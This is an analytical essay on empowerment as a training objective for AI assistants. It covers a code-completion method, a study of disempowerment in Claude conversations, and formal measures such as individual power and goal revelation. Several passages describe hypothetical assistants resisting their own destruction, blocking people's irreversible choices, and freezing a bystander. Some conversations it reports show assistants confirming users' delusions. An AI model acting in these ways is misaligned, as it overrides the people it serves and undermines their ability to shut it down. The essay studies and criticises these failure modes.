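Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When a person and a model write a program together, each action adds some tokens, and the state is the text so far. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a person could write 10⁵⁰ different ten-token passages, which is far too many to list.

People can type any passage at any point in any document, so their potential empowerment over ten tokens is always about 166 bits, and an assistant that tried to maximise it could do nothing to increase it.

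As with the lamp, the designer's definition of the state determines which futures count as different. Renaming a variable (the label a program uses for a stored value) leads to a different state if the state is the program's text, but usually not if it is what the program does when it runs.

### The likelihood threshold

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, by Evan Ellis, Vivek Myers and colleagues (2025), proposes a method called Empower. The assistant learns from a collection of finished text, so unlike in ESR, it doesn't have to practise with its partner.

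1. Take a program from the collection and cut it off at a random point.
2. Use a language model to calculate how likely each of the tokens that actually came next was.
3. Multiply these probabilities together one token at a time, and keep the longest continuation whose product stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to write that continuation and then stop.

In symbols, the length of the continuation is

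$$i^* = \max\{\, i : -\log_2 \hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta \,\}$$

where $\ell_{1:n}$ is the text so far, $\hat\pi$ is the language model's estimate and $\eta$ sets the threshold. The condition is the same as requiring a probability above $2^{-\eta}$, so $\eta = 1$ gives a threshold of 0.5.

Suppose a programmer has typed `for i`, the start of a loop, and the original program continues as in this table.

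| Next token | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| `in` | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| `range` | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| `(` | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| `n` | 0.40 | 0.31 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant learns to write the first three tokens and stop. The programmer then types the fourth, which sets how many times the loop runs. The first three tokens are needed for almost any loop of this kind, so typing them would have had little effect on what the program does. Stopping there is meant to let the programmer spend their effort on choices like the fourth token.

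The rule doesn't always stop the assistant at a decision, because the product of the token probabilities falls with every token. If every token has a probability of 0.95, the assistant stops after 13 tokens, even though none of them involved much of a choice. If the first token has a probability of 0.6, the assistant writes it, even though four in ten writers would have written something else.

### Why this might count as empowerment

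The derivation starts from the effective empowerment of a single action, in this case whatever the person writes next:

$$I(\ell^H; \ell^+ \mid \ell) = H(\ell^H \mid \ell) - H(\ell^H \mid \ell^+, \ell) \le H(\ell^H \mid \ell) \approx -\log_2 \hat\pi(\ell^H \mid \ell)$$

In this formula, $\ell$ is the text so far, $\ell^H$ is what the person writes next and $\ell^+$ is the later text. The inequality holds because entropy can't be negative. The approximation uses a language model's predictions in place of the person's real habits, and the one thing the person did write in place of an average over everything they might write.

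That last step can be very inaccurate. Suppose programmers end a certain loop at `n` 90% of the time and at `n+1` the other 10%. The entropy is 0.47 bits, but the estimate is 0.15 bits when the sampled program has `n` and 3.32 bits when it has `n+1`. The rule would treat this choice as obvious in nine programs out of ten, even though choosing the wrong end point for a loop is a common cause of bugs.

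If the estimate is accurate, predictable text gives its writer little effective empowerment, but the inequality doesn't show that unpredictable text gives them a lot. However, when the state is the text and nobody deletes anything, the later text always reveals what the person wrote, so the two sides of the inequality are equal. Effective empowerment then measures only how unpredictable the writing is, so an unusual variable name counts as much as an equally unusual choice of method.

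The derivation also doesn't show that the person's total influence increases. If the assistant writes exactly what the person would have written, the finished program is the same. The person has made the same decisions with less typing, which is useful, but they haven't gained a new option, unlike someone who has a door opened for them that they couldn't open themselves.

### Tests with simulated programmers

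Ellis and colleagues trained assistants on attempted solutions to 4,138 competitive programming questions. Language models wrote these solutions, although the method is meant to learn from human writing. Three small models served as assistants, and a larger model simulated the programmer. In each round, the assistant suggested code without seeing the question. The simulated programmer accepted or rejected the suggestion, then wrote up to ten tokens of its own.

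The table shows what percentage of 554 new problems the programmer solved. The second column of results is for assistants that were trained on the same data but learned to always stop after 20 tokens. The last two columns are for untrained assistants, with and without a limit of ten tokens.

| Programmer and assistant | Empower | Trained, 20 tokens | Untrained, 10 tokens | Untrained, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
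| Gemma 27B, Llama 8B | 17.6 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 27B, Qwen 8B | 17.8 | 8.6 | 9.0 | 9.2 |
| Gemma 27B, Qwen 14B | 17.0 | 8.8 | 6.2 | 8.6 |
| Llama 70B, Llama 8B | 28.2 | 9.7 | 15.6 | 17.0 |
| Llama 70B, Qwen 8B | 21.8 | 16.7 | 19.8 | 18.3 |
| Llama 70B, Qwen 14B | 24.9 | 14.5 | 17.4 | 16.1 |

Empower did best in every row, though its lead over the ten-token assistant in the fifth row is within the margin of error. It also did best on a score that gives less credit for a correct solution the more the programmer had to read and write. The comparison with the fixed-length assistants is the most informative because they learned from the same programs as Empower and differed only in where they stopped, so it shows that a good stopping point matters.

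The original abstract of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* claims that Empower increased the programmer's success rate by an average of 192% over a trained baseline. That figure is hard to reconcile with the published results. Compared with the 20-token assistants, the average gain was about 117% with Gemma as the programmer and 98% with Llama. Only the fourth row of the results shows a gain of about 192%. The abstract of the 2026 conference version omits the figure.

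The results also don't include a programmer working alone. The programmers were larger models than their assistants and could see the question, so bad suggestions may have hurt more than good ones helped, and Empower may have done better partly because it interfered less.

### The study with people

Eighteen people each tried one of two Python problems, such as simulating a player who walks around a grid and must avoid lava. They worked alone for 25 minutes, then spent 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant was a Llama 8B model trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant was which.

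| Measure | Empower | Untrained | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who would enjoy using it more | 14 | 4 | 0.015 |
| People who found its suggestions more relevant | 11 | 7 | 0.240 |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 | |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% | 0.0002 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 | |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 | 0.0118 |

The preference is fairly convincing for such a small study. Its p-value matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give 0.031. The p-value for acceptance is probably too small, because it matches a test that treats the roughly 9,700 suggestions as independent, although they came from only 18 people. People accepted a larger share of Empower's suggestions but fewer in total, about 17 per person compared with 21.

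Ellis and colleagues conclude that Empower "completes the obvious and no more", but the threshold they used makes this doubtful. In the main simulated tests, $\eta$ was 0.32, which requires a continuation to have a probability of at least 0.80. In the user study, $\eta$ was 4, which lowers the requirement to 0.06. The stricter setting would stop after the second token of the loop example, while the looser one would write all four tokens and continue. They chose the looser setting because people in a pilot study tended to prefer it. People may therefore want an assistant to make some decisions for them, at least when they can easily reject the result.

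We also can't tell from the study which part of the training people liked. The other assistant had no extra training and made suggestions nearly twice as long, so people may simply have preferred shorter suggestions or a model trained on similar programs. A better comparison would have been one of the trained assistants that stop after a fixed number of tokens. The published results don't include how many people solved their problem with each assistant, or whether they felt in control.

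### Is predictable text unimportant?

Empower assumes that if a model can predict what someone will write, that person doesn't need to write it. This is often reasonable for code, which contains many standard phrases. But the model's prediction reflects what writers usually do, and a particular user may want something else. If most programs sort a list from smallest to largest, the assistant will learn to suggest that order, and a user who needs the reverse will have to notice the error.

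Some predictable text matters because of who writes it. Most people who reach the last page of a contract sign it, but few would want software to sign for them. A student's answer to an exercise may be easy to predict, but the student learns by working it out. Conversely, the name of a variable can be hard to predict without mattering to anyone.

This problem could get worse as models improve. A model with enough information about a user could predict most of what they write, so at the same threshold the assistant would do most of the writing. With a perfect predictor, the assistant would write everything. Ellis and colleagues partly avoid this by withholding the question from the model that calculates the probabilities. With the question, that model could probably predict much more of the solution.

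Empower is more accurately described as a way of learning when to stop. The assistant always trains on whatever the original writer wrote next, and the rule only determines how much of it to include. A simpler explanation for why this works is that a model that is unsure what comes next is more likely to be wrong, so stopping there avoids mistakes, whether or not the user has an important decision to make. Researchers could separate this explanation from empowerment by looking at decisions that a model predicts correctly but users want to make themselves, which the programming experiments don't do.

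### Disempowerment in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for signs that ordinary AI assistants disempower people. The conversations came from one week in December 2025, and the researchers were from Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto. They didn't test any assistant trained to maximise a user's empowerment, so the study can't show whether such training would help.

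Their definition counts a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't truly their own, or their actions don't fit their values. This is very different from measuring empowerment as channel capacity. A prisoner with few options can still be empowered, while someone whose assistant has wrongly convinced them that their neighbours are spying on them is disempowered, even if their actions have as much effect as ever.

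A transcript rarely reveals what a person truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured *disempowerment potential*, meaning that a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. They divided it into three patterns:

- In reality distortion, the assistant might give the user false beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion.
- In value judgment distortion, the user leaves moral judgments to the assistant, such as whether they are a good person.
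- In action distortion, the user hands over decisions or actions that involve their values, such as what to write to a partner.

One language model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest. Anthropic published the approximate rates in its summary of the study.

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
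| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

These rates are uncertain. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief. They found such signs for reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and for action distortion in 0.018%. These rates are probably underestimates, because people who regret following an assistant's advice may never go back and tell it. In one group of about 50 cases, users had sent messages, often to partners or relatives, that the assistant wrote or coached them to write. Many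 then regretted it, and some said the message didn't sound like them.

Moderate or severe disempowerment potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, and was below 1% in those about software development. Empower has therefore been tested in one of the areas where this kind of disempowerment is rarest. It might be less suitable for personal messages. An apology is full of stock phrases that a model can easily predict, but the recipient may care a lot about who wrote it.

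### Do people like being disempowered?

Sharma and colleagues also studied over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three patterns, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average when there were signs that value judgment or action distortion had actually happened. When there were signs of actual reality distortion, the share stayed above average, presumably because people who have adopted a false belief don't know it is false.

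People who choose to rate a conversation may not be typical, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. Still, these results are a reason not to treat user approval as evidence of empowerment, including in the coding study, where the main result was which assistant people would enjoy more.

Many developers train assistants with a preference model, which learns to predict which replies people will prefer and then serves as a reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. They generated 32 replies to each prompt and used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen replies were disempowering about as often as replies picked without the model, so training with a preference model may do little by itself to reduce disempowerment. The researchers suggest making empowerment an explicit part of the reward.

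### Scoring assistants on user agency

A reward of that kind needs a way to judge whether a reply supports the user. *EELMA* (2025) estimates a language model's own empowerment, meaning its control over the future, as a possible warning sign of power-seeking. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) is closer to what is needed because it scores assistants on behaviours that support human agency, which it defines as a person's capacity to deliberately shape their future through action. It found low to moderate support overall, with large differences between developers and between behaviours.

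*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of effects, including health, relationships, learning and people's sense of agency. It tests ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations, with no real users and with another model as the judge. The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant tests but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1%. Experts agreed with the judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. These totals combine 809 measures, so we can learn little from them about agency in particular.

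In ImpactBench, completing a student's task without teaching them anything counts as harmful. An assistant trained with Empower could do this for a beginner when the next line is obvious to the model but not to the beginner.

*HumanAgencyBench* suggests that supporting agency can conflict with training models to follow instructions. This conflict appears in the Claude conversations. Anthropic reports that users in the potentially disempowering conversations usually asked for what they got, including verdicts on their relationships and messages to send. An assistant that withheld these to protect a user's agency would be overriding the user's own choice.

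## When does more influence leave a partner no better off?

More influence leaves a partner no better off when it affects only things the partner doesn't care about, or when the partner can't use that influence to get the result it wants. An agent rewarded for increasing people's influence can also work against those who want to give up some of their options, for example by having a child.

The essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* argues that a safe AI doesn't need a detailed, accurate model of our values and "simply needs to empower us". This assumes that a partner with more influence can also get more of what it wants. To test that, we need a separate measure of whether the partner can get what it wants.

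### Capability and individual power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose such a measure. They define a goal as a set of states that a person might want the world to be in. The person's capability for goal $g$ in state $s$ is

$$C(s,g) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ satisfies } g \\ 0 & \text{if the game has ended without } g \\ \gamma_h\, \mathbb{E}[C(s',g)] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

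Here $s'$ is the next state if the person pursues $g$, and $\gamma_h$ is a discount factor. Capability is the probability of reaching the goal, discounted for every step it takes. If $\gamma_h = 0.9$, a goal that the person is certain to reach in two steps has a capability of 0.81.

The assistant doesn't need to know which goal the person has, but it does need a model of how the person would behave with each possible goal. The model can include mistakes and false expectations. Individual power then combines the capabilities for all the goals in a list:

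$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C(s,g)^\zeta$$

The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1 and gives extra weight to goals the person can reach reliably. Heitzig and Potham suggest a value of 2. Suppose someone might want either tea or coffee, and ignore any delay in making it.

| Chance of tea if they want tea | Chance of coffee if they want coffee | Individual power | Average chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
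| 100% | 100% | 1 bit | 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 0.70 bits | 90% |
| 100% | 0% | 0 bits | 50% |
| 70% | 70% | −0.03 bits | 70% |
| 50% | 50% | −1 bit | 50% |

(Heitzig and Potham normally require every state to satisfy at least one goal, which rules out negative values. The table leaves out this requirement because the person has no drink yet.)

Someone who can always get tea but never coffee scores slightly higher than someone with a 70% chance of getting whichever drink they want. If both people want tea and coffee equally often, the second person gets what they want more often despite the lower score. This result comes from an axiom that power increases when capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. Heitzig and Potham defend the axiom with an easier case, in which a choice between two certain outcomes gives more power than a choice between two coin tosses. Their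 main argument for $\zeta = 2$ is that it makes the scores symmetric. Complete control over $k$ outcomes scores $\log_2 k$, and no control over $k$ equally likely outcomes scores $-\log_2 k$.

One advantage of individual power over empowerment is that it accounts for people's mistakes. Suppose a person chooses from a menu in which each option satisfies a different goal, and picks the right option with probability $e^\beta/(e^\beta + k - 1)$, where $k$ is the number of options and $\beta = 2$.

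| Options | Chance of picking the right one | Individual power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits | 1.00 bit |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits | 2.58 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 bits | 4.32 bits |

An assistant that maximised individual power would offer this person six options, while one that maximised empowerment would offer as many as it could.

Heitzig and Potham also consider a person who gives the wrong order 10% of the time. With $\gamma_h = 0.99$, asking for confirmation once raises the person's capability from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking a second time lowers it slightly, because the extra delay and mistaken answers outweigh the benefit of catching more errors. An assistant that maximised empowerment would have no reason to ask. These are calculations in very small models, and Heitzig and Potham leave tests with people to future work.

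### A chain from goals to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, connect individual power to empowerment through a quantity they call goal revelation. It measures how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens:

$$I(G;\xi \mid s) = H(G) - H(G \mid \xi, s)$$

Here $G$ is the person's goal and $\xi$ is the course of events over a fixed number of steps. If the person is equally likely to have any of four goals and events always reveal which, goal revelation is 2 bits. It is zero if the same things happen whatever the goal. Their main theorem says

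$$B(s) \le I(G;\xi \mid s) \le I(A \to \xi \mid s) \le \mathcal{E}(s)$$

On the left, $B(s)$ is a minimum, or floor, that they calculate from individual power. Suppose an observer guesses that the person wanted whatever they got. If people usually attain their goals, this guess is usually right, so events must carry information about the goal. A standard result called Fano's inequality turns the accuracy of the guess into a number of bits:

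$$B = \log_2 N - h(e) - e \log_2(N-1), \qquad e = 1 - \frac{2^{I(s)}}{N}$$

In this formula, $N$ is the number of goals, $e$ is the highest error rate the observer could have, and $h(e)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $e$. The floor is zero if $e$ is at least as high as the error rate of random guessing. For the person who gets the right drink 90% of the time, the floor is 0.53 bits with $\zeta = 1$ and 0.30 bits with $\zeta = 2$.

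Next, goal revelation can't exceed $I(A \to \xi \mid s)$, the directed information from the person's actions to what happens. The goal affects the world only through those actions, so events can't carry more information about the goal than about the actions. Closed-loop empowerment $\mathcal{E}(s)$ is the maximum of this directed information over every way the person could behave, so the value for their actual behavior can't exceed it.

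Individual power isn't part of the chain and can be greater than empowerment. In the earlier example with two lamps and a 10% failure rate, someone who might want either lamp has 0.70 bits of individual power with $\zeta = 2$ but only 0.53 bits of empowerment.

The theorem assumes that the person keeps one goal throughout, that everyone can see the whole state, and that the assistant doesn't know the goal and responds only to the current state. The floor also requires that the goals are equally likely, that none is already satisfied, and that no course of events satisfies two of them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues can meet the last condition by counting only the first goal the person reaches, so if someone makes tea and then coffee, only the tea counts.

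According to the paper, the language model Claude did the derivations and wrote the code, and other language models checked the work. The proofs mostly apply standard results, and the two counterexamples that follow are small enough to check by hand.

The chain guarantees that someone who can reliably attain many goals has at least a certain amount of empowerment, but the counterexamples show why someone with that much empowerment may still be unable to reliably attain many goals.

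### Seven useless switches

A person stands in a hall with four rooms and a board of seven switches. They want to be in one of the rooms and don't care about the switches. The assistant can make either the doors or the switches respond to the person, but not both. The person has three steps and can't leave a room after entering it.

If only the switches work, the person can flip one of the seven switches or do nothing at each of the three steps, which gives $8^3 = 512$ possible courses of events, or 9 bits of empowerment. If only the doors work, the person can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or stay in the hall throughout, which gives 13 possibilities, or 3.70 bits.

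| What responds | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Goals the person can attain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches | 9 bits | 0 bits | None |
| Doors | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | All four |

An assistant that maximised empowerment would therefore keep every door shut. The person would push at the door they wanted and it would not open, so the events would reveal nothing about their goal.

The switches also score higher under the 2005 definition, which counts only final states. They give 64 possible boards (6 bits), while the doors give five possible positions (2.32 bits). The rule against leaving a room does favour the switches, but even if the person could move freely between rooms, the doors would allow 85 courses of events, far fewer than the switches' 512.

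Two working switches are enough for the example. With three steps, they allow 27 courses of events, compared with 13 for the doors. Adding switches or steps can make the gap as large as we like, while the goals never require more than 2 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues think that real surroundings often have this structure. For instance, people care whether a room is clean, but not where each particle of dust is.

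### A swapped interface

In the other counterexample, the person has some influence over what they care about, but their actions produce the wrong result. Suppose a drinks machine has a button for tea and a button for coffee. Each works 90% of the time, and otherwise the machine dispenses nothing. Someone then swaps the wires, and the person keeps pressing the button labelled with the drink they want.

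| Machine | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Success rate | Floor ($\zeta = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly wired | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| Swapped | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits | 0% | 0 bits |

An observer who sees coffee come out of the swapped machine knows that the person wanted tea, so the swap doesn't change goal revelation. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that a measure can't guarantee any level of success if swapping the goals' labels leaves it unchanged. Reddy and colleagues' scrambled keyboard is a one-step example of the same problem.

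The success rate falls to zero only if the person doesn't adapt. A regular user of the drinks machine would soon learn to press the other button, much as several people in the cursor experiment found a half turn easy to handle. The swap matters more when someone gets only one attempt, or when the wiring keeps changing.

Capability has a related limitation because it depends on the assistant's model of the person. If the modelled person knows how the machine is wired, they press the correct button and the swap doesn't reduce their individual power. The assistant can detect the problem only if its model includes what the person believes about the machine.

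Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also derive a floor that works for overlapping goals and uses records of real interactions. It compares how often people attain the goal they are pursuing, $\bar P$, with how often they would satisfy a goal by chance, $q$:

$$I(G;\xi \mid s) \ge \bar P \log_2 \frac{\bar P}{q} + (1-\bar P)\log_2 \frac{1-\bar P}{1-q}$$

If people succeed 90% of the time and the chance rate is 30%, the floor is 1.15 bits. But if each person wants one of four goals and always gets one of the other three, the floor is still 0.42 bits. Anyone who monitors a system this way therefore has to check that success is *above* the chance rate, and has to know what each person was trying to do, which is information that empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

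### How often do the measures agree?

The counterexamples show that the measures can disagree completely, but not how often they do. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state the person had eight actions, each leading to five possible outcomes with random probabilities. Each outcome was a possible goal, and the person always took the action most likely to produce the one they wanted.

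The same state ranked highest for both empowerment and goal revelation in 57.8% of the environments, and for both goal revelation and the floor in 41.8%. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare this level of agreement to a coin flip, but two states picked at random from 50 would match only 2% of the time. When the top states differed, the difference was often small. On average, the state with the highest goal revelation ranked at the 98th percentile for empowerment.

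Average empowerment was 0.585 bits, average goal revelation was 0.497 bits and the average floor was 0.274 bits. The person's goal contained 2.32 bits of information, so most of that information never reached the observer. Nearly all of this loss came from noise, but an average of 0.138 bits was lost because two goals sometimes required the same action.

The rank correlation between empowerment and the floor was 0.58. This comparison matters more for an assistant because only the floor depends on whether people attain their goals. But these environments could not contain useless switches or swapped buttons, because every outcome was a possible goal and the person always knew what each action did. Even so, the rank correlation between empowerment and goal revelation fell from 0.86 with three goals and four actions to 0.70 with eight goals and twelve actions. We don't know how well the measures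 would agree in a real home or workplace.

### Can a better measure avoid the problem?

One possible repair is effective empowerment, which measures what people actually do. In the hall, someone who keeps pushing at a door that won't open has no effective empowerment, so the assistant would correctly prefer to make the doors work. If people always act the same way for a given goal, the information from their actions equals goal revelation, which supports the choice made in ESR. The repair doesn't help with the swapped machine, where goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits.

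The repair also depends on the person sticking to their goal. If someone gave up on the doors and flipped the switches at random, their actions could generate up to 9 bits of information unrelated to their goal. An assistant that maximised effective empowerment would then have a reason to keep the doors shut.

Another fix is to leave the switches out of the state, so that flipping them no longer counts. But if one of them controls the heating, the assistant will ignore a switch that matters.

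Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, restrict the person's actions instead of the outcomes. They calculate the capacity using only ways of acting that achieve a required average value:

$$\max_{p(a)} I(A; S_n \mid s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[Q(s,A)] \ge \bar Q$$

Here $A$ is a sequence of $n$ actions, $S_n$ is the state it leads to, $Q$ is the expected total reward, and $\bar Q$ is the requirement. Suppose the doors work, the game ends after three steps, and ending in room 1 earns 1 point while ending anywhere else earns nothing. With no requirement, the person has 2.32 bits of influence. If they must average at least half a point, they have 2 bits, and if they must get the full point, they have none. When only the switches work, the person can't meet either requirement, so this measure would reveal the problem.

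Catenacci Volpi and Polani designed the measure for an agent with a task of its own, and they acknowledge that the agent may have to give up some empowerment to pursue its goal. An assistant could use the measure for a partner only if someone told it what the partner valued. The measure also can't detect a swapped interface, because it is calculated as if the agent knows where each action leads.

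Individual power uses a list of goals instead of a single one. This solves the switch problem if the list contains only the rooms, since the person then has 2 bits of individual power when the doors work and no attainable goals when they don't. But someone has to write the list, and Heitzig and Potham point out that including many more variations of some goals than others can distort the result. They suggest avoiding this by making every possible state a goal. In the hall, that would bring the switch problem back. A person who never makes mistakes could reach 64 arrangements of the switches but only five positions, so individual power would be 6 bits with the switches and 2.32 bits with the doors (ignoring delay).

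Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the list of goals from what language models have learned about human goals, which wouldn't require data about a particular person. They also suggest giving each goal a probability and updating it as the assistant watches the person. This seems sensible, but it makes the method partly goal inference. It also adds another way to fail, because an assistant or its developers could end up with a list of goals that are easy to satisfy.

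### Choices that reduce later options

All of these measures treat more options as better, but people often choose to have fewer. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* describes this as perhaps the main risk of maximising empowerment, and gives the example of a family that chooses to have a child, which leaves it with fewer options.

A calculation shows when an assistant would obstruct such a choice. Suppose someone has eight options each year that they can reverse and a ninth that they can't. Taking the ninth leaves them with no further choices, which is much harsher than having a child but simplifies the arithmetic. They have 3.17 bits of empowerment with all nine options available, and 3 bits if the assistant blocks the ninth. Over two years, blocking it gives a total of 6 bits, while leaving it available gives 6.34 bits minus 3.17 times the probability that they take it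 in the first year.

The assistant therefore does better by blocking the ninth option if the person is more than about 11% likely to use it. Over three years, that threshold falls to about 5%. The assistant would block the option for people who wanted it and leave it open to those unlikely to use it. This is the same mistake as blocking the corridor in the dead-end grid, except that a longer horizon makes it worse.

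Individual power gives the same numbers if each option is a goal that the person can attain with certainty. Heitzig and Potham's full rule also gives extra weight to times when a person has little power. With the rule's simplest settings, the two-year limit falls to about 3%.

Heitzig and Potham argue that their assistant would delay an irreversible order but eventually obey it, since otherwise the person couldn't attain the goal at all. This is right in their example, where the person wants either A or B and has no other options. But it doesn't follow when the person has many other options, because the person then loses little if the assistant blocks one of them.

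Some restrictions increase a person's options in the long run. A gate at the top of the stairs protects a small child from an injury that would limit them far more, and someone who makes it harder to buy a drug they're addicted to may keep more control over their life. Measuring empowerment over a long enough horizon can account for these cases, but not for ordinary spending, such as buying a good meal with money that could have bought something else later. People want power partly to use it up, and an assistant that only maximised the power they had left would always advise them to save.

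In Heitzig and Potham's model, a person can pause the assistant or irreversibly destroy it. In one set of calculations, the person has 100 bits of power with the assistant's help and 90 bits without it. The assistant leaves the pause button working if the person's chance of pressing it at each step is below about 1 in 11. It disables the destroy button unless it expects the person almost never to press it. Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that this is undesirable, because the assistant prevents its destruction only when that destruction would reduce human power. But a person might reasonably prefer less power and no assistant.

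Adding "have a child" or "get rid of the assistant" to the list of goals would give the assistant some reason to allow that goal. However, individual power weights every goal equally, so having a child would count no more than visiting one particular holiday destination. To give it more weight, the designer would have to decide how much it matters to people.

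## Whose empowerment should count when several people are affected?

An assistant should probably take account of everyone it affects, because a reward for one person's empowerment gives it no reason to avoid taking options from others. Deciding how to weigh one person's loss against another's gain is harder. If the assistant adds up everyone's empowerment, a large gain for one person can outweigh the loss of another's last remaining option. Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham have designed an aggregate that makes such trades harder, but their only simulation includes just one person.

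### User, assistant and bystander

Yang and colleagues studied the problem in small grids with three agents: an assistant, a user and a bystander. The assistant earns reward for the user's empowerment but not for the bystander's. The user and the bystander are programs that take the shortest route to a goal square, score a point on arrival and then get a new goal. Boxes can block their way, and the assistant can move the boxes.

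To measure the effect on the bystander, Yang and colleagues add up the bystander's empowerment over an episode and compare two assistants in the same grid:

$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A)$$

Here $J_B$ is the discounted total, $\pi_A$ is the trained assistant's policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference policy, in this case random action. If $D_B$ is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander.

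The experiment used 100 random layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. In each layout, one assistant was trained to increase the user's empowerment and another to help with the user's goal. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Trained on user's empowerment | Trained on user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
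| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The choice of reward made a significant difference only for the two most capable assistants. In the bottom row, the assistant trained on the user's goal repeatedly froze the bystander when it tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that this assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference, while the other assistant already assumed that the bystander would move at random when it estimated empowerment. They didn't test this explanation.

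By this definition any loss counts, however small, so an assistant that helped and harmed bystanders equally often would score about 50%. With the two most capable empowerment assistants, the bystander did at least as well as with a random assistant in most layouts. The 96% is much stronger evidence of harm. The danger doesn't come from the layout alone, since the same layouts were much safer with the other reward.

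Whether the bystander counts as disempowered also depends on the baseline used for comparison. In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner by a box. The trained assistant left the box in place because the user never needed that corner, whereas a random assistant that can move any box will eventually free the bystander. The measure therefore counts the trained assistant as disempowering the bystander, although the bystander would have been just as trapped with no assistant.

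Yang and colleagues examined the layouts where the bystander lost the most. When the assistant could only push boxes, it moved them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. When it could also pull them, it arranged the boxes to form a narrow gap and stood in it, though not in every training run. The bystander was therefore most vulnerable where a single box or the assistant's body could block a route.

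They also prove that the bystander loses overall if the assistant's harmful choices take more from the bystander than its other choices give back. This nearly restates the definition, and a designer can't use it to predict which layouts are dangerous.

### Adding up both people's empowerment

An obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues call this joint empowerment, but van der Heiden and colleagues used that term for a measure that treats a whole team as one agent.

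They tested the summed reward in 110 layouts where a person had to collect a key before entering the goal. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. That share is much higher than in most of the random layouts, so these layouts probably contained more conflict than usual. The summed reward raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. Bystanders also scored more points, but users scored significantly fewer. In the one layout with published training curves, the user still did better than with a random assistant.

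Because empowerment is a logarithm, adding bits is the same as multiplying numbers of options. Suppose the user has eight options (3 bits) and the bystander has two (1 bit). If blocking a door gives the user 32 options and leaves the bystander with one, the sum rises from 4 bits to 5, so the assistant blocks the door. The assistant would accept any trade that multiplies one person's options by more than it divides the other's, regardless of who started with more. This may be why the sum made no difference in so many layouts.

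Yang and colleagues gave both people equal weight, and they point out that nobody knows the right weights. Different weights would only change how much the user must gain to outweigh the bystander's loss. If the bystander's bits counted three times as much, a gain of more than 3 bits for the user would still justify taking the bystander's last bit.

### A fair aggregate

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed a different way of combining people's power, and Heitzig and Potham developed it further in 2026. They begin with individual power, $I_h$, which depends on how reliably person $h$ could attain each of many possible goals. The aggregate at one moment is

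$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

where $\xi$ sets how strongly the assistant avoids inequality. With $\xi = 1$, a person who can attain any of $k$ goals for certain adds $1/k$ to the sum, and a smaller sum gives a higher score. Going from two goals to one adds 1/2 to the sum, while going from eight to 32 removes only 3/32. Since nobody can add less than zero, there is a limit to how much one person's gains can pay for.

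| Person A | Person B | Plain sum | Aggregate ($\xi = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 3 bits | 6 | 2.00 |
| 5 bits | 1 bit | 6 | 0.91 |
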